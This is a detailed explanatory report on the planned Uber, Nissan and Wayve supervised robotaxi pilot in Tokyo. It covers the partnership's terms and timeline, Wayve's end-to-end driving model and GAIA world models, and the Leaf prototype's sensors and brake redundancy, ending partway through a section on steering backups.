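# The Uber, Nissan and Wayve robotaxi pilot in Tokyo

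## What have the companies agreed, and how far has the pilot got?

The ride-hailing company Uber, the Japanese carmaker Nissan and the British software company Wayve plan to offer robotaxi rides in Tokyo from late 2026. They announced a memorandum for the project on 12 March 2026. Wayve's software will drive electric Nissan Leafs, which passengers will order in the Uber app. A trained driver will sit at the wheel to watch the software and take over when necessary. The drivers will come from Hinomaru Kotsu, a Japanese taxi company that joined the project in August. As of 5 December 2026, no public report shows that passengers have begun to ride.

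Uber, based in California, started in 2010 and has recorded more than 79 billion trips since, according to its August announcement, published on Webull as *Uber Partners with Hinomaru Kotsu for Robotaxi Pilot Deployment in Tokyo*. In this project, it supplies the customers and the system that matches them with cars. The driving technology comes from another company, and Uber has similar arrangements with other developers, including Amazon's Zoox in the United States.

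Nissan, which builds the Leaf, was already working with Wayve before the robotaxi plan because it wants Wayve's software in the cars it sells to ordinary buyers.

Wayve, founded in 2017 and now based in London, makes the Wayve AI Driver, software that learns to drive from driving data. The company intends to fit it into many makes of car. SoftBank and Nvidia are among Wayve's backers, and it has been Uber's partner since August 2024, according to World Auto Forum's *Nissan, Uber, Wayve unveil robotaxi tie-up*. In February 2026 Wayve announced a valuation of $8.6 billion, according to Columbia Gorge News's report on the Tokyo plan.

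Uber and Nissan also invested in Wayve's $1.2 billion funding round, and Uber promised more capital as Wayve's robotaxi deployments reach milestones, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's *UK self-driving firm Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform*. So when the heads of Uber and Nissan praise Wayve's technology, their companies have a financial interest in its success.

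### A robotaxi with a driver in it

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated system. Companies use the word both for services with a person on board to supervise the system and for services without one, though the two are very different. The supervisor, called a safety operator or safety driver, is trained to watch the system from behind the wheel and take control when needed.

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 that the standards body SAE International maintains. Two of its levels matter most here. At Level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises and stays responsible. Many cars on sale today can do this on a motorway. At Level 4 the system drives with no human ready to take over, within stated limits of place and conditions. Autocar's *Leaf it alone* explains that a Level 4 car needs no human intervention even in an emergency,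 and may have no pedals or steering wheel at all. (Level 3 lies between them: the car drives itself for a stretch, but a person must take over when it asks.)

The limits on a Level 4 system are called its operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. A street in central Tokyo might be inside the domain on a dry afternoon but outside it during a typhoon. The significance of a Level 4 claim depends on the domain, since a shuttle that circles one business park and a taxi that drives around a whole city can both qualify.

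Uber and Wayve began supervised rides in London in September. Customers there who request an UberX may be matched with a Wayve car and can switch to a conventional one, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). If Tokyo works the same way, the app would offer passengers a Nissan Leaf with a Hinomaru Kotsu driver in the driver's seat. The car would pull out, keep its lane and stop at lights without the driver touching the controls.

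A robotaxi taking a passenger home might meet a delivery van blocking a narrow street, with a cyclist coming the other way. The software might wait for the cyclist and then edge round the van. It might move too soon and the safety operator would brake, which counts as an intervention. Or the operator, unsure what the car is about to do, might take the wheel a second early, and nobody in the car would learn what the software would have done. In all three cases the passenger gets home and may well tell friends about a ride in a self-driving taxi.

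Without the operator, only the first case would still be fine. In the second, nobody would be there to brake. In the third, the software would have to find its own way past the van or decide to stop somewhere safe. Because a supervised ride relies on both the software and the operator, a smooth one is weak evidence that the car could have made the trip alone.

In a release of 16 March, Wayve (2026) described the Leaf prototype for the pilot as built on computers and sensors designed for Level 4. This describes the hardware's intended use. SAE's standard also assigns levels by what the designers intend a feature to do, so an engineer can correctly say that a Level 4 system is being tested with a human at the wheel. The companies have not assigned a level to the first Tokyo rides, but to passengers they will look like Level 2, because the car drives and a human has to watch it.

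### What the memorandum settles

Wayve, Uber and Nissan agreed in a memorandum of understanding to develop robotaxis together and start the work needed to deploy them, according to their joint release, *Wayve, Uber and Nissan Announce Collaboration on Robotaxis* (Business Wire). In such a memorandum, parties record what they intend to do together, often before they have negotiated a binding contract. The companies plan to put Wayve's driving system in a Nissan vehicle and connect the vehicle to Uber's platform. A trained safety operator will be in the car during the initial phase.

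The companies' main commitment is that they "will begin preparations for a pilot deployment in Tokyo by late 2026". This could mean only that preparations will have begun by then, but elsewhere in the same release the companies described the pilot itself as planned for late 2026. Four days later Wayve wrote of trials "beginning in late 2026", and by August Uber was calling the launch "scheduled". Late 2026 is therefore a fair reading of the target for first rides, though the companies announced no penalty for missing it.

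In March, the companies did not say how many cars the pilot would use, what area it would serve, what a ride would cost, how long the pilot would last, what result would count as success or when the safety operator would be removed. Wayve wrote that the companies aim to move on from safety operators "as validation continues", and Uber wrote in August that fully driverless operation would come "in the future, subject to regulatory approval", but neither statement gives a date by which to judge whether the project is late.

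Plans to expand beyond Tokyo are less firm than some reports suggest. The Nation Thailand's *Nissan to Launch Robotaxi Service with Uber* (2026) reports that Nissan plans eventually to expand the service across Japan and overseas. But according to World Auto Forum, Nissan's chief executive, Ivan Espinosa, told reporters that the partners were discussing whether to extend their cooperation to other markets. Wayve and Uber have their own plan for robotaxis in more than ten cities, but the March release does not commit Nissan to supplying the cars for all of them.

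The whole pilot also depends on the Japanese authorities. In March the companies made it "subject to discussions with relevant authorities", without naming the authorities or the permissions they would seek. Several news outlets, including Autocar and Columbia Gorge News, reported this as "subject to approval". The companies' own wording is broader, since discussions can end in a formal permit, informal consent or a request for changes. Uber itself mentioned regulatory approval only for the later, driverless stage.

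In March Uber was still choosing a licensed taxi partner. On 13 August it named Hinomaru Kotsu, which will run the fleet from day to day, as Holloway (2026) reported in *Uber taps Hinomaru Kotsu to run Tokyo robotaxi pilot fleet*. Under the August announcement, the safety operator will be an experienced Hinomaru Kotsu driver behind the wheel. The March description was only of a trained person "in the car", with no employer named.

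### What "first" means

In the March release, the companies called the deal "Uber's first autonomous vehicle partnership in Japan". The claim covers only Uber's own partnerships, and nothing in the public record contradicts it.

The American company Waymo and its Japanese partners have been running test cars on public roads in seven of Tokyo's wards since April 2025, with taxi drivers on board, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*, so the project is not the city's first robotaxi trial. Besides Wayve, Uber's technology partners with cars in Tokyo include Nuro, a Californian company that also works with the carmaker Lucid. Nuro had begun testing there by the day of the announcement, as Bloomberg's *US Self-Driving Startup Nuro Begins Testing on Tokyo Streets* (2026) shows, but its tests are not an Uber service in Japan.

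The phrase also doesn't mean the deal is exclusive. Nothing in the joint release stops Uber from adding a second supplier of self-driving cars in Tokyo, or Nissan from offering its robotaxi to a different app. "Autonomous vehicle partnership" describes the kind of business the companies want to build, so it doesn't mean that the first cars will carry passengers without a driver.

### From road tests to the end of 2026

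The project's public history is short.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Wayve and Uber become partners | World Auto Forum |
| Early 2025 | Wayve starts testing its technology in Japan | Business Wire |
| 12 March 2026 | Uber, Nissan and Wayve announce the memorandum and give a first look at the Leaf prototype | Business Wire |
| 16 March 2026 | Wayve confirms that the pilot will use this prototype, which it and Nissan are to exhibit at Nvidia's GTC conference | Wayve |
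| 13 August 2026 | Uber names Hinomaru Kotsu as fleet operator | Holloway |
| 3 September 2026 | Uber and Wayve begin supervised rides in London | Nordqvist |

The entry for early 2025 is based on a remark by Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, who said in the March release that the company had been testing "throughout Japan" since then. Kendall didn't give distances, list cities or say how many interventions there were. His remark shows that Wayve had experience in Japan before the Tokyo pilot, but not how well the cars drove or how much of the testing took place in the kind of traffic a Tokyo taxi meets.

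After the London launch, News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* reported on 4 September that trial operations in Tokyo would start by the end of 2026. CoRRiENTE's Japanese-language report *WayveとUber、英国初の自動運転配車サービスをロンドンで開始。年内には東京にも展開へ* (2026) repeated the timetable the next day. No later dated news of the Tokyo plan has surfaced, whether of a start date, a service area, the number of cars or a delay.

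There has been no news of the pilot for three months, and it is hard to tell what that means. The companies' target runs to 31 December, so as of 5 December the pilot is not late. They now have both a prototype and an operator with drivers for it, which they did not in March. But they have not announced where the service will run, as companies normally would within four weeks of a public opening, and there is no sign that the talks with the authorities have finished. These facts are consistent with either a small launch in the last days of the year or a delay into 2027.

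## How does Wayve's AI drive a car?

The Wayve AI Driver is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in data from the car's sensors and outputs a path for the car to follow. Wayve's engineers run the network on recordings of real driving and adjust the parameters until the output comes close to what good drivers did, rather than relying on hand-written rules for cyclists or parked vans. This is called end-to-end learning because Wayve trains one system to go from sensor data to driving decisions, instead of joining separately engineered modules.

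### Past a parked van

Suppose a robotaxi turns into a Tokyo side street 4.5 metres wide. A delivery van 1.8 metres wide is stopped against the left-hand wall, and a cyclist is coming the other way. A sensible driver would wait, because the Leaf is also about 1.8 metres wide and passing the van now would leave the cyclist 90 centimetres, minus the width of the wing mirrors.

Wayve's network has to process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. At 18 km/h, the car travels half a metre between rounds of processing. In each round, the network takes in camera images, the direction the car needs to go and, in cars with the necessary sensors, radar and laser measurements. It outputs a trajectory, which sets out where the car should be at each moment over the next few seconds. A controller then turns the start of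 that trajectory into a steering angle and a command to the motor or brakes.

The first trajectory might stop the car four metres behind the van. A tenth of a second later, the network produces a new one from new images. If the cyclist wobbles, the car stops for longer. Once the cyclist is past, the trajectory bends to the right, round the van and back. The car waits for the cyclist by following a series of slightly different trajectories, without the network making a separate decision to wait.

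An older, modular system would handle the same street in separate stages. Its perception module would draw a box labelled "van" 12 metres ahead and one labelled "cyclist" at 30 metres, approaching at 4 metres a second. An HD map, a detailed survey of lanes, signs and kerbs that the company made beforehand, would show exactly where the road ends. The prediction module would extend the cyclist's track and calculate that the bicycle will reach the van in 4.5 seconds. The planning module would then compare going with waiting and choose to wait, perhaps applying a rule that the car must stay at least a metre from a cyclist.

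If a modular car went when it should have waited for a cyclist, an engineer could check the log for the fault, such as a missing box for the cyclist or a wrong predicted speed. But each module passes on only what its designers thought to include. A box labelled "cyclist" leaves out that the rider is looking down at a phone. In an end-to-end system, a detail like that can affect the trajectory without anyone specifying it in advance, if training has taught the network to use it.

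Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, described this contrast in an autumn 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Kendall conceded that the distinction is now less clear, because every serious developer uses learned components somewhere, but said the older approach remains in the hand-built connections between components and the reliance on HD maps.

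### Copying human drivers

The simplest way to train an end-to-end system is imitation learning. Engineers record a human driver for many hours and cut the recording into N moments. For each moment i they have the sensor data, oᵢ, and the driver's action, aᵢ. The network, f, turns sensor data into an action of its own, and which action depends on its parameters, θ. Training looks for the parameters that make the average difference between the two actions as small as possible:

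θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ d( f(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

Here d is a measure of difference, for example the squared distance in metres between the model's trajectory and the human's. If the human stopped four metres behind the van and the model would have stopped at three, that moment adds one to the sum. The computer works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the average, makes those changes and repeats the process many times.

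The choice of d can change how the car drives. Suppose half the drivers in the recordings waited for the cyclist and half went through briskly before the bicycle arrived. A model that minimises squared distance learns to average the two, so it creeps into the gap at half speed and meets the cyclist there, which none of the drivers did. Developers can avoid this by having the network produce several candidate trajectories, each with a probability, and then choosing one.

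A model trained to imitate human drivers learns their bad habits as well as their skills, unless someone filters the recordings first. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve can tell from its human driving data where assertive driving becomes aggressive, and that it sets a limit there.

### Why small errors grow

A model can score very well on recorded driving and still drive badly, because on the road the next camera image depends on what the model did rather than on what a human driver did. If the car stops 20 centimetres further to the right than any human would have, its cameras show a view slightly unlike anything in the training data. The model's next trajectory is then likely to be a little worse, which leads to a view even less like the training data.

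Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, then at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. If a trip has T steps, the model has a probability e of making a mistake at each step, measured in situations that human drivers got into. Each step also gets a penalty from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). Until its first mistake, the car is in familiar situations. In the worst case, it never returns to them, and every remaining step gets a penalty of 1. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil up to T steps, so the car's total penalty exceeds the human's by at most e × T × T, or eT².

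A year later Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed how to reduce the bound to roughly eT. In their method, engineers let the model drive, record the situations it gets into, ask an expert what the right action was in each, add the answers to the training data and train the model again. The training data then includes examples of how to recover when the car is 20 centimetres too far right.

With ten steps a second and one mistake in 10,000 steps, the two bounds come out like this:

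| Length of trip | Steps (T) | Copying only (eT²) | Also learning from its own states (eT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 36 steps, or 3.6 seconds of the worst possible driving | 0.06 steps |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 3,600 steps, or 6 minutes | 0.6 steps |

A trip ten times as long raises the first bound a hundredfold and the second tenfold.

These bounds are upper limits, not forecasts. The eT² bound assumes that one mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, whereas real cars correct small drifts all the time. The eT bound uses the model's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which may be higher than its error rate on human recordings. It also assumes that an expert who took over after a mistake could recover with little further harm. An expert could do that if the car was slightly too far right, but not if it had already hit the cyclist. Even the better bound therefore gives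 little reassurance about crashes, and a developer has to make the first serious mistake very rare.

Recent academic work shows the same gap between predicting and driving. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents an end-to-end system and tests it on two public benchmarks. NAVSIM scores the short trajectory that a system proposes for each of a set of real recorded scenes. The system got 90.5 points out of 100, close to the human drivers' 94.8. In Bench2Drive, a system drives through a simulated world where its actions affect what happens next, and there it completed 31% of the routes successfully. The tests also differ in their images and scoring, so compounding errors can't account for the whole drop. The 31% was the best result among the methods the paper compared, not a record for the field, and Wayve's far larger system was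 not included. Still, the result is a good reason to check whether any impressive score comes from a test in which the system actually drove.

### What goes into Wayve's training

According to Ingenia, Wayve's first demonstration was a system that learned to drive in a day from camera footage, with a safety driver correcting it occasionally. With less than 40 hours of data that employees had collected around Cambridge, the model could soon drive round the block and respond to traffic lights. The corrections were the kind that Ross and his colleagues had in mind, because they came in situations that the model had got into by itself.

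The method today is a loop on a much larger scale. Wayve gathers recordings from its own cars in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and adds data from carmakers and other companies' fleets, as it explained in Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025). Delivery vans run by the British companies Asda, Ocado and DPD contribute some of it, according to Ingenia, and the total comes to tens of petabytes. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

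Most of the recorded driving is ordinary, and a trained network can learn little more from it. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve therefore uses software to group similar recordings and pick out the unusual ones. It also looks for situations that the current model handles badly and gives them more weight in the next round of training. The result is one large model shared by all the fleets, which Wayve updates every month. Engineers then derive smaller versions to fit each car's sensors and computer. Kendall estimates that over 99% of the cost and effort goes into the shared model, which is why Wayve can offer it to many carmakers. New versions go through simulation and an internal safety approval before they are used on the road, where the cars collect the next batch of recordings.

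In Tokyo, the safety operators' interventions could also feed this loop. Each one marks a situation the software got into that a professional taxi driver didn't like. But because careful operators take the wheel early, the model gets few examples of recovering from a bad position. Collecting more of these on public streets would be unsafe, so Wayve generates them instead.

### Testing in generated video

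A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will unfold. Given a few seconds of video and the car's next actions, it produces the video that might follow. Wayve calls its series of world models GAIA, for "Generative AI for Autonomy".

Wayve built its world model because dangerous events are rare. Drivers in the United States crash about once every 535,000 miles, and 0.064% of those crashes involve hitting a tree, according to a Wayve release published by Automotive World. That is one collision with a tree in roughly 840 million miles of driving, too few for any test fleet to gather enough examples. Waymo (2026) has described its own world model for the same purpose.

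Wayve's first world model, in 2018, had 100,000 parameters and could predict an image of the road measuring 30 pixels by 3, Kendall told Sequoia Capital. Even so, the company used it as a simulator to train a driving program by trial and error. GAIA-1, in 2023, had nine billion parameters and was trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London, The Decoder reported. It turned video into a sequence of symbols and predicted them one after another, much as a chatbot predicts text.

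Its successor works differently. Wayve's paper *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts in detail. The first compresses 24 frames from one camera, about 31 million numbers, into about 81,000 numbers that still hold what matters in the scene. The second, which has 8.4 billion parameters, works on these compressed clips.

To train it, the researchers take a real clip, usually keep the beginning as it is, and mix the rest, x, with random noise, ε:

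x(τ) = τx + (1 − τ)ε

When τ is 0, the mixture is pure noise, and when τ is 1, it is the real clip. The network takes the mixture as input and must output x − ε, the direction from the noise to the real video. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and move in that direction step by step to produce a new compressed clip. The other half of the compressor then turns this clip back into pictures. The network can generate video for up to five cameras at once, so that a cyclist who leaves the front camera's view appears in the side camera's.

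GAIA-2 is useful for testing because engineers can control the scenes it generates. They can set the car's speed and the curve it follows, place other road users by drawing boxes for them, and choose the weather, the time of day, the number of lanes and the state of the traffic lights. So they could take the recording of the van and the cyclist and make it night, add rain, or bring the bicycle three metres closer. They could also generate what the cameras would have shown if the car had gone instead of waiting. If the driving software's output sets the speed and curve for the next frames, the software is driving inside the generated scene and has to respond to the results of its decisions, as in Bench2Drive but with realistic images.

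Russell and colleagues trained GAIA-2 on driving in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, but not Japan. In December 2025 Wayve released GAIA-3, a 15-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as much data, from several continents. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that GAIA-3 renders road signs more sharply and can generate safety-critical "what-if" scenes. Sharper signs should help in Tokyo, where stop signs are in Japanese, though it is unclear from "several continents" how much of the new data comes from Japan.

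Such a test can be trusted only so far, because a world model learns from recordings that contain almost no crashes. Its picture of the last half-second before a crash is partly guesswork, however real it looks. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the research, lists as an open question how far photorealistic video improves a system's planning, rather than just supplying extra training data. An issue brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI policy and research, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model meant for safety-critical use. Kendall's own view is fairly close to this. Asked which advances the field still needs, Kendall named measurement first, including a simulator that closes the gap with the real world. A GAIA test in which the car hits the cyclist is therefore more useful than a thousand in which it doesn't,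 because it points engineers to a weakness they can check.

Wayve has disclosed much more about its simulator than about its driver. It has published the number of layers in GAIA-2, for example. Its public accounts of the AI Driver do not give the number of parameters, the measure of difference it trains on, or how much it learns by imitation and how much by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gets a score for the results. They do not describe the version for the Leaf either. Such secrecy is normal for a commercial product, but it means outsiders can't calculate e for Wayve's car or say which of the two bounds is closer to its situation.

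### New cities without an HD map

Wayve says its software runs without HD maps, a geofence or retraining for each city (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). HD maps take time to make and roadworks put them out of date, so a car that doesn't need one could start work in a new place much sooner.

"Mapless" means that the car drives without a detailed survey of the streets. It still needs a map to plan a route to the passenger's address, and in the Mercedes cars Wayve's software connects to the carmaker's own map interfaces, as Lambert noted. On the street with the van, a car without a survey has to judge from its sensors where the road ends and whether there is room to pass. This makes it less likely to rely on outdated information, but it also has no survey to consult when a parked lorry hides a stop sign.

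Wayve's main evidence is its AI-500 Roadshow, a 2025 tour in which a single model drove in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, with no fine-tuning for any of them. The model's training data came from 70 countries, a figure News On Japan mistakenly gave for the tour. In the first 90 cities, the cars drove for over 10,000 hours, an average of about 110 hours per city, and half of those hours were in dense urban areas. A person supervised the driving throughout. The stops included the back streets of Yokohama and Chiyoda, the central Tokyo ward that contains the Imperial Palace.

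Wayve describes these drives as "zero-shot", a machine-learning term for doing a task in a new setting without training on data from that setting. The company applies the term loosely to many of the cities. According to the release that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan published, Wayve had no local data for 219 of them, less than 10 kilometres of driving for 260 (the wording leaves open whether these include the 219), and less than 100 kilometres for a further 81. Ten kilometres is a tiny part of a dataset of that size, so having that much local data makes little difference. The 219 cities are still the strictest test of the claim, though even there the training data may include plenty of driving in neighbouring towns.

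So the drives took place, on a scale that would be very hard to reach if each city needed a survey first. But neither the release nor the post on the first 90 cities includes the number of interventions, the distance between them or the reasons for them, so readers can't judge how well the drives went. A model could have completed this tour whether it needed help every two kilometres or every two thousand. Journalists' rides don't settle the question either. Fortune (2026) reported that the only rough moment on a three-mile loop in North London with the Associated Press was firm braking for a changing traffic light, but almost any competent system can drive three miles well.

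Wayve divides driving into safety, flow (how smooth the ride is) and utility, which covers navigation and the meaning of signs and road markings. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that safety and flow are almost the same in every country, but utility is harder to carry over because signs are in new languages and driving customs differ. That seems plausible. A van blocking half a street looks much the same in Leeds and in Setagaya, but the system has to be able to read a sign to know that it closes a street to cars between seven and nine in the morning.

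Wayve's earlier expansions support a modest version of the claim. When the company moved from the United Kingdom to the United States, its software needed 500 hours of American data to approach its British performance, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported in March 2025. In Germany, the next new country, the software performed three times as well before any fine-tuning as it had at the start in the United States, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. Experience in each country seems to make the next one easier, but with no local experience the software started well behind in the United States, and local data closed much of the gap.

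### The results from Japan

Japan should be easier for Wayve than the United States was in one respect, because people there drive on the left, as in Britain. The software completed drives on its first day in the country, with no HD map. Its performance doubled within a month, with Japanese data making up 1% of the training set, and within three months Wayve had a new global model with 2% Japanese data, according to EVMagz. After that work, Japan showed the largest improvement by the company's count, up to 275%, followed by the United States with 210%, Germany with 190% and the United Kingdom with 150%.

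These figures show little about how good the driving is. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reported that the doubling was on the company's internal metric, and Wayve has not defined this metric in public. If it is the distance between interventions, a gain of 275% could mean going from 4 kilometres to 15, or from 4,000 to 15,000. A car that averages 15 kilometres would need a human to intervene on most taxi shifts, while one that averages 15,000 might go for months without it.

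The percentages do support the claim about data efficiency. If a small share of Japanese recordings was enough to double performance, the model had already learned elsewhere most of what it needed in Japan. The gains in the other three countries also suggest that adding Japanese data did not make the software worse in Britain, a risk when engineers retrain a network on new material.

Kendall said that Wayve first drove in Tokyo about four months before it showed journalists a Nissan test car there in September 2025. By the end of 2026 it will have driven there for more than a year and a half, with its own fleet collecting data. Its software will already have driven the pilot's streets many times, in the same cars or very similar ones, so the pilot will not test zero-shot driving. That familiarity is good for passengers, but it makes a smooth pilot weak evidence of how the same car would drive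 in Sapporo in January.

### A driver that is hard to inspect

The oldest objection to end-to-end learning is that nobody can see why the car acted as it did. If the Leaf pulled out in front of the cyclist, the log would contain the images, the trajectory and a huge number of unlabelled intermediate values. Engineers could retrain the network on similar scenes and find that the car now waits, but it would be much harder to show that it waits for the right reason and would still wait if the cyclist wore dark clothes or a cement mixer replaced the van.

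Eiichi Akashi, the technology chief of Wayve's partner Nissan, raises this objection too. He called Wayve's system the "most advanced" but "difficult to peer into" in an interview for *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters story published by Claims Journal. His team was assessing the software for the Elgrand, a family van that Nissan plans to sell with it in Japan by March 2028.

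Kendall replies that it is naive to expect any complex intelligent machine to be interpretable in the strict sense, with a single line of code to blame for each outcome, and that the tools for studying learned systems have become much better. Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, argued in the Reuters story that hand-written safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee. A modular car is also not fully transparent, because its perception module is usually a neural network too, so an engineer can see that the cyclist's box was missing but not always why.

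Wayve's LINGO model, which handles both images and language, can comment on a drive and answer questions about it. Kendall imagines regulators using it to ask why a car did something. This would help find faults, but the explanations are limited as evidence of safety because they are also outputs of a trained network. A model can learn to produce the sentence "I am waiting for the cyclist" from recordings of people saying such things, even if the car is actually waiting because of something else in the image, perhaps a van's brake lights. Similarly, the screen in Wayve's London cars shows riders the planned path (Wayve, 2026) but not the reason for it.

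Much of the industry has compromised by having a learned system propose a trajectory and conventional software check it against fixed limits. Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting called this kind of hybrid the mainstream of development at a Tokyo industry summit in September, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026). At the same event, Nvidia, one of Wayve's backers, presented a design in which a classical system and a learned one each produce a trajectory and a separate layer chooses between them. Waymo told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale", and it uses rules and maps alongside its own models.

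Kendall told Sequoia Capital that such hybrids often combine the worst of both approaches or just add cost. His criticism has some merit. A checker that always required one metre of clearance would stop the Leaf from hitting the cyclist, but on a street 4.5 metres wide it might also stop the car from ever passing a van with a pedestrian beside it. Still, Wayve does not rely on data alone. According to the Reuters story, its system produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. Kendall has also said that the architecture must be safe by design, because more data will not eliminate every error.

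The disagreement is therefore about whether anything outside the learned network can overrule it. If the safety map is separate software with its own access to the sensors, engineers can test it independently, and a fault in the network won't necessarily affect how the car drives. If the same network produces both the map and the trajectory, one error can affect both. For example, if the network misses a cyclist, the map will omit the cyclist and the trajectory won't account for them. Wayve has not published enough to tell which design it uses.

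Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop and deploy, but he would not call either technology safer than the other. His university has ties to Wayve. The two jointly developed a framework for testing the datasets behind self-driving cars, which the university presented in *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). Checking the data is a sensible first step because the system learns its behaviour from it. If the recordings contain few narrow streets at night, engineers have reason to distrust the car there before it makes a mistake. But good coverage does not prove that the network learned the right lesson, and Nissan's engineers were still undecided on that point in July, almost four months after the company agreed to put Wayve's software in a taxi.

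## What must change in a Nissan Leaf before it can drive itself?

Even with flawless software, an ordinary Leaf could not safely drive with nobody at the wheel, because Nissan designed it for a person who watches the road and can push the brake pedal when a part breaks. A robotaxi needs sensors and a computer to replace the driver's eyes and judgement, and backup brakes and steering in case the main ones fail. Wayve has described the prototype's sensors and computer in some detail, but it has published almost nothing about backup brakes and steering.

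### Sensors and computers

The prototype is based on the third-generation Leaf, according to Electric Drives' *Nissan, Uber, Wayve team up for electric robotaxis*. In its March release, Wayve listed cameras and radar all around the car, additional forward-facing radar, and one forward-facing lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses.

Each type of sensor makes up for weaknesses in the others. A camera can read a road sign, but it sees poorly in the dark, and software has to infer distances from its images. Radar measures distance and speed directly, even in rain, but shows an object's shape only coarsely. Lidar gives a precise three-dimensional picture and can detect objects farther away than cameras can, as Nissan's *Next-generation ProPILOT* explains. Because the prototype's lidar faces forward, the car has only cameras and radar to detect a scooter approaching from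 behind.

Wayve didn't give the number of cameras or radars on the Leaf. Nissan has published full counts for two other test vehicles, an electric Ariya with Wayve's software and a Serena van described in Nissan's *Mobility Services Development*.

| Test vehicle | Cameras | Radars | Lidars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf robotaxi prototype | All round, number undisclosed | All round and forward, number undisclosed | 1, facing forward |
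| Ariya with Wayve's software | 11 | 5 | 1, on the roof |
| Serena van | 14 | 9 | 6 |

The Leaf has a single lidar, so it looks closer to the Ariya, a prototype for cars that Nissan wants to sell to the public, than to the Serena. Having only one lidar should also lower the cost of each robotaxi.

The Leaf's computer has two of Nvidia's Thor processors, arranged according to an Nvidia design called DRIVE Hyperion. Hyperion sets out how the computers, sensors, networking and safety systems fit together, so that each carmaker doesn't have to work this out itself. Nvidia (2026) confirmed that the Chinese carmakers BYD and Geely are developing Level 4 vehicles on Hyperion, and that Nissan is doing so with Wayve's software. Nvidia calls such vehicles "level 4-ready", but Wayve still has to supply software that can drive an empty car.

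Nvidia also offers a safety system called Halos OS, built on an operating system certified to ASIL D, the strictest grade in the car industry's standard for electronic safety. It includes active-safety software that acts as "guardrails" for the AI. These could be the kind of outside check that Kendall criticises developers for bolting onto a learned network. Wayve wrote that the prototype runs on Nvidia's operating system with support from Halos, but did not say whether the Leaf uses the guardrails or whether they can overrule the AI Driver.

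### A brake failure at 40 km/h

If a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a Leaf travelling at 40 km/h, Wayve's software may produce the right trajectory, but the car won't slow down if its main brake controller has failed. This small computer turns a request to slow down into pressure at the wheels.

If the brakes lost power assistance, a safety operator would press the pedal. In most cars, the pedal can still push brake fluid to the wheels and stop the car, although the driver has to press harder and the car travels further before stopping. At Level 2, the brake system therefore relies on the driver as a backup.

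A driverless car needs a second brake unit that can build up pressure without anyone's foot. It also needs a way to notice the fault, for example by comparing the deceleration that the computer requested with what the motion sensors measure. If v is the speed, t the delay before the car starts to slow and a its deceleration, the stopping distance is:

d = vt + v² / 2a

The delays and decelerations below are illustrative, not measurements of the Leaf.

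| How the car stops from 40 km/h | Delay | Deceleration | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main brakes work normally | 0.2 seconds | 7 m/s² | 11 metres |
| Main controller fails, second brake unit takes over | 0.3 seconds | 5 m/s² | 16 metres |
| Main controller fails, electric motor slows the car | 0.3 seconds | 2 m/s² | 34 metres |
| Main controller fails, operator presses the pedal | 1.5 seconds | 3 m/s² | 37 metres |
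| Nothing slows the car except air and tyres | None | 0.15 m/s² | About 410 metres |

In this example, the second brake unit does better than the operator, mainly because a person needs time to realise that the car isn't braking. But the operator might see that there is room to steer round the pedestrian. The electric motor can slow the car by working as a generator, but it is a poor sole backup because a full battery can take in little of the energy this produces.

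Engineers call such backup equipment redundancy, and its value depends on how independent the two parts are. Say each brake unit fails once in 100,000 hours of driving. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both happen in the same hour is one in 10 billion. But perhaps 1% of failures have a cause that disables both units, such as a shared fuse, water in a connector or a bug in code that both use. With p as the failure rate of each unit and β as the share of failures with a common cause, the chance of losing both is roughly:

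p² + βp = 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷

In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven ten hours a day, a car would then lose both brake units about once every three years, instead of once every 2,700 years. So a carmaker that fits two brake units has to show how well it has separated them. It also has to test the backup regularly, because a backup that has failed unnoticed can't take over when the main unit fails.

### Steering, power and computing

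When the power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can usually still turn the wheel with more effort. A driverless car needs a second steering motor, or a second set of windings and electronics in the same motor. The backup has to respond quickly, because if the steering stuck straight ahead as the Leaf entered a bend with a 50-metre radius at 40 km/h, the car would be 1.2 metres off course after one second, enough to put it in the next lane or on the pavement.

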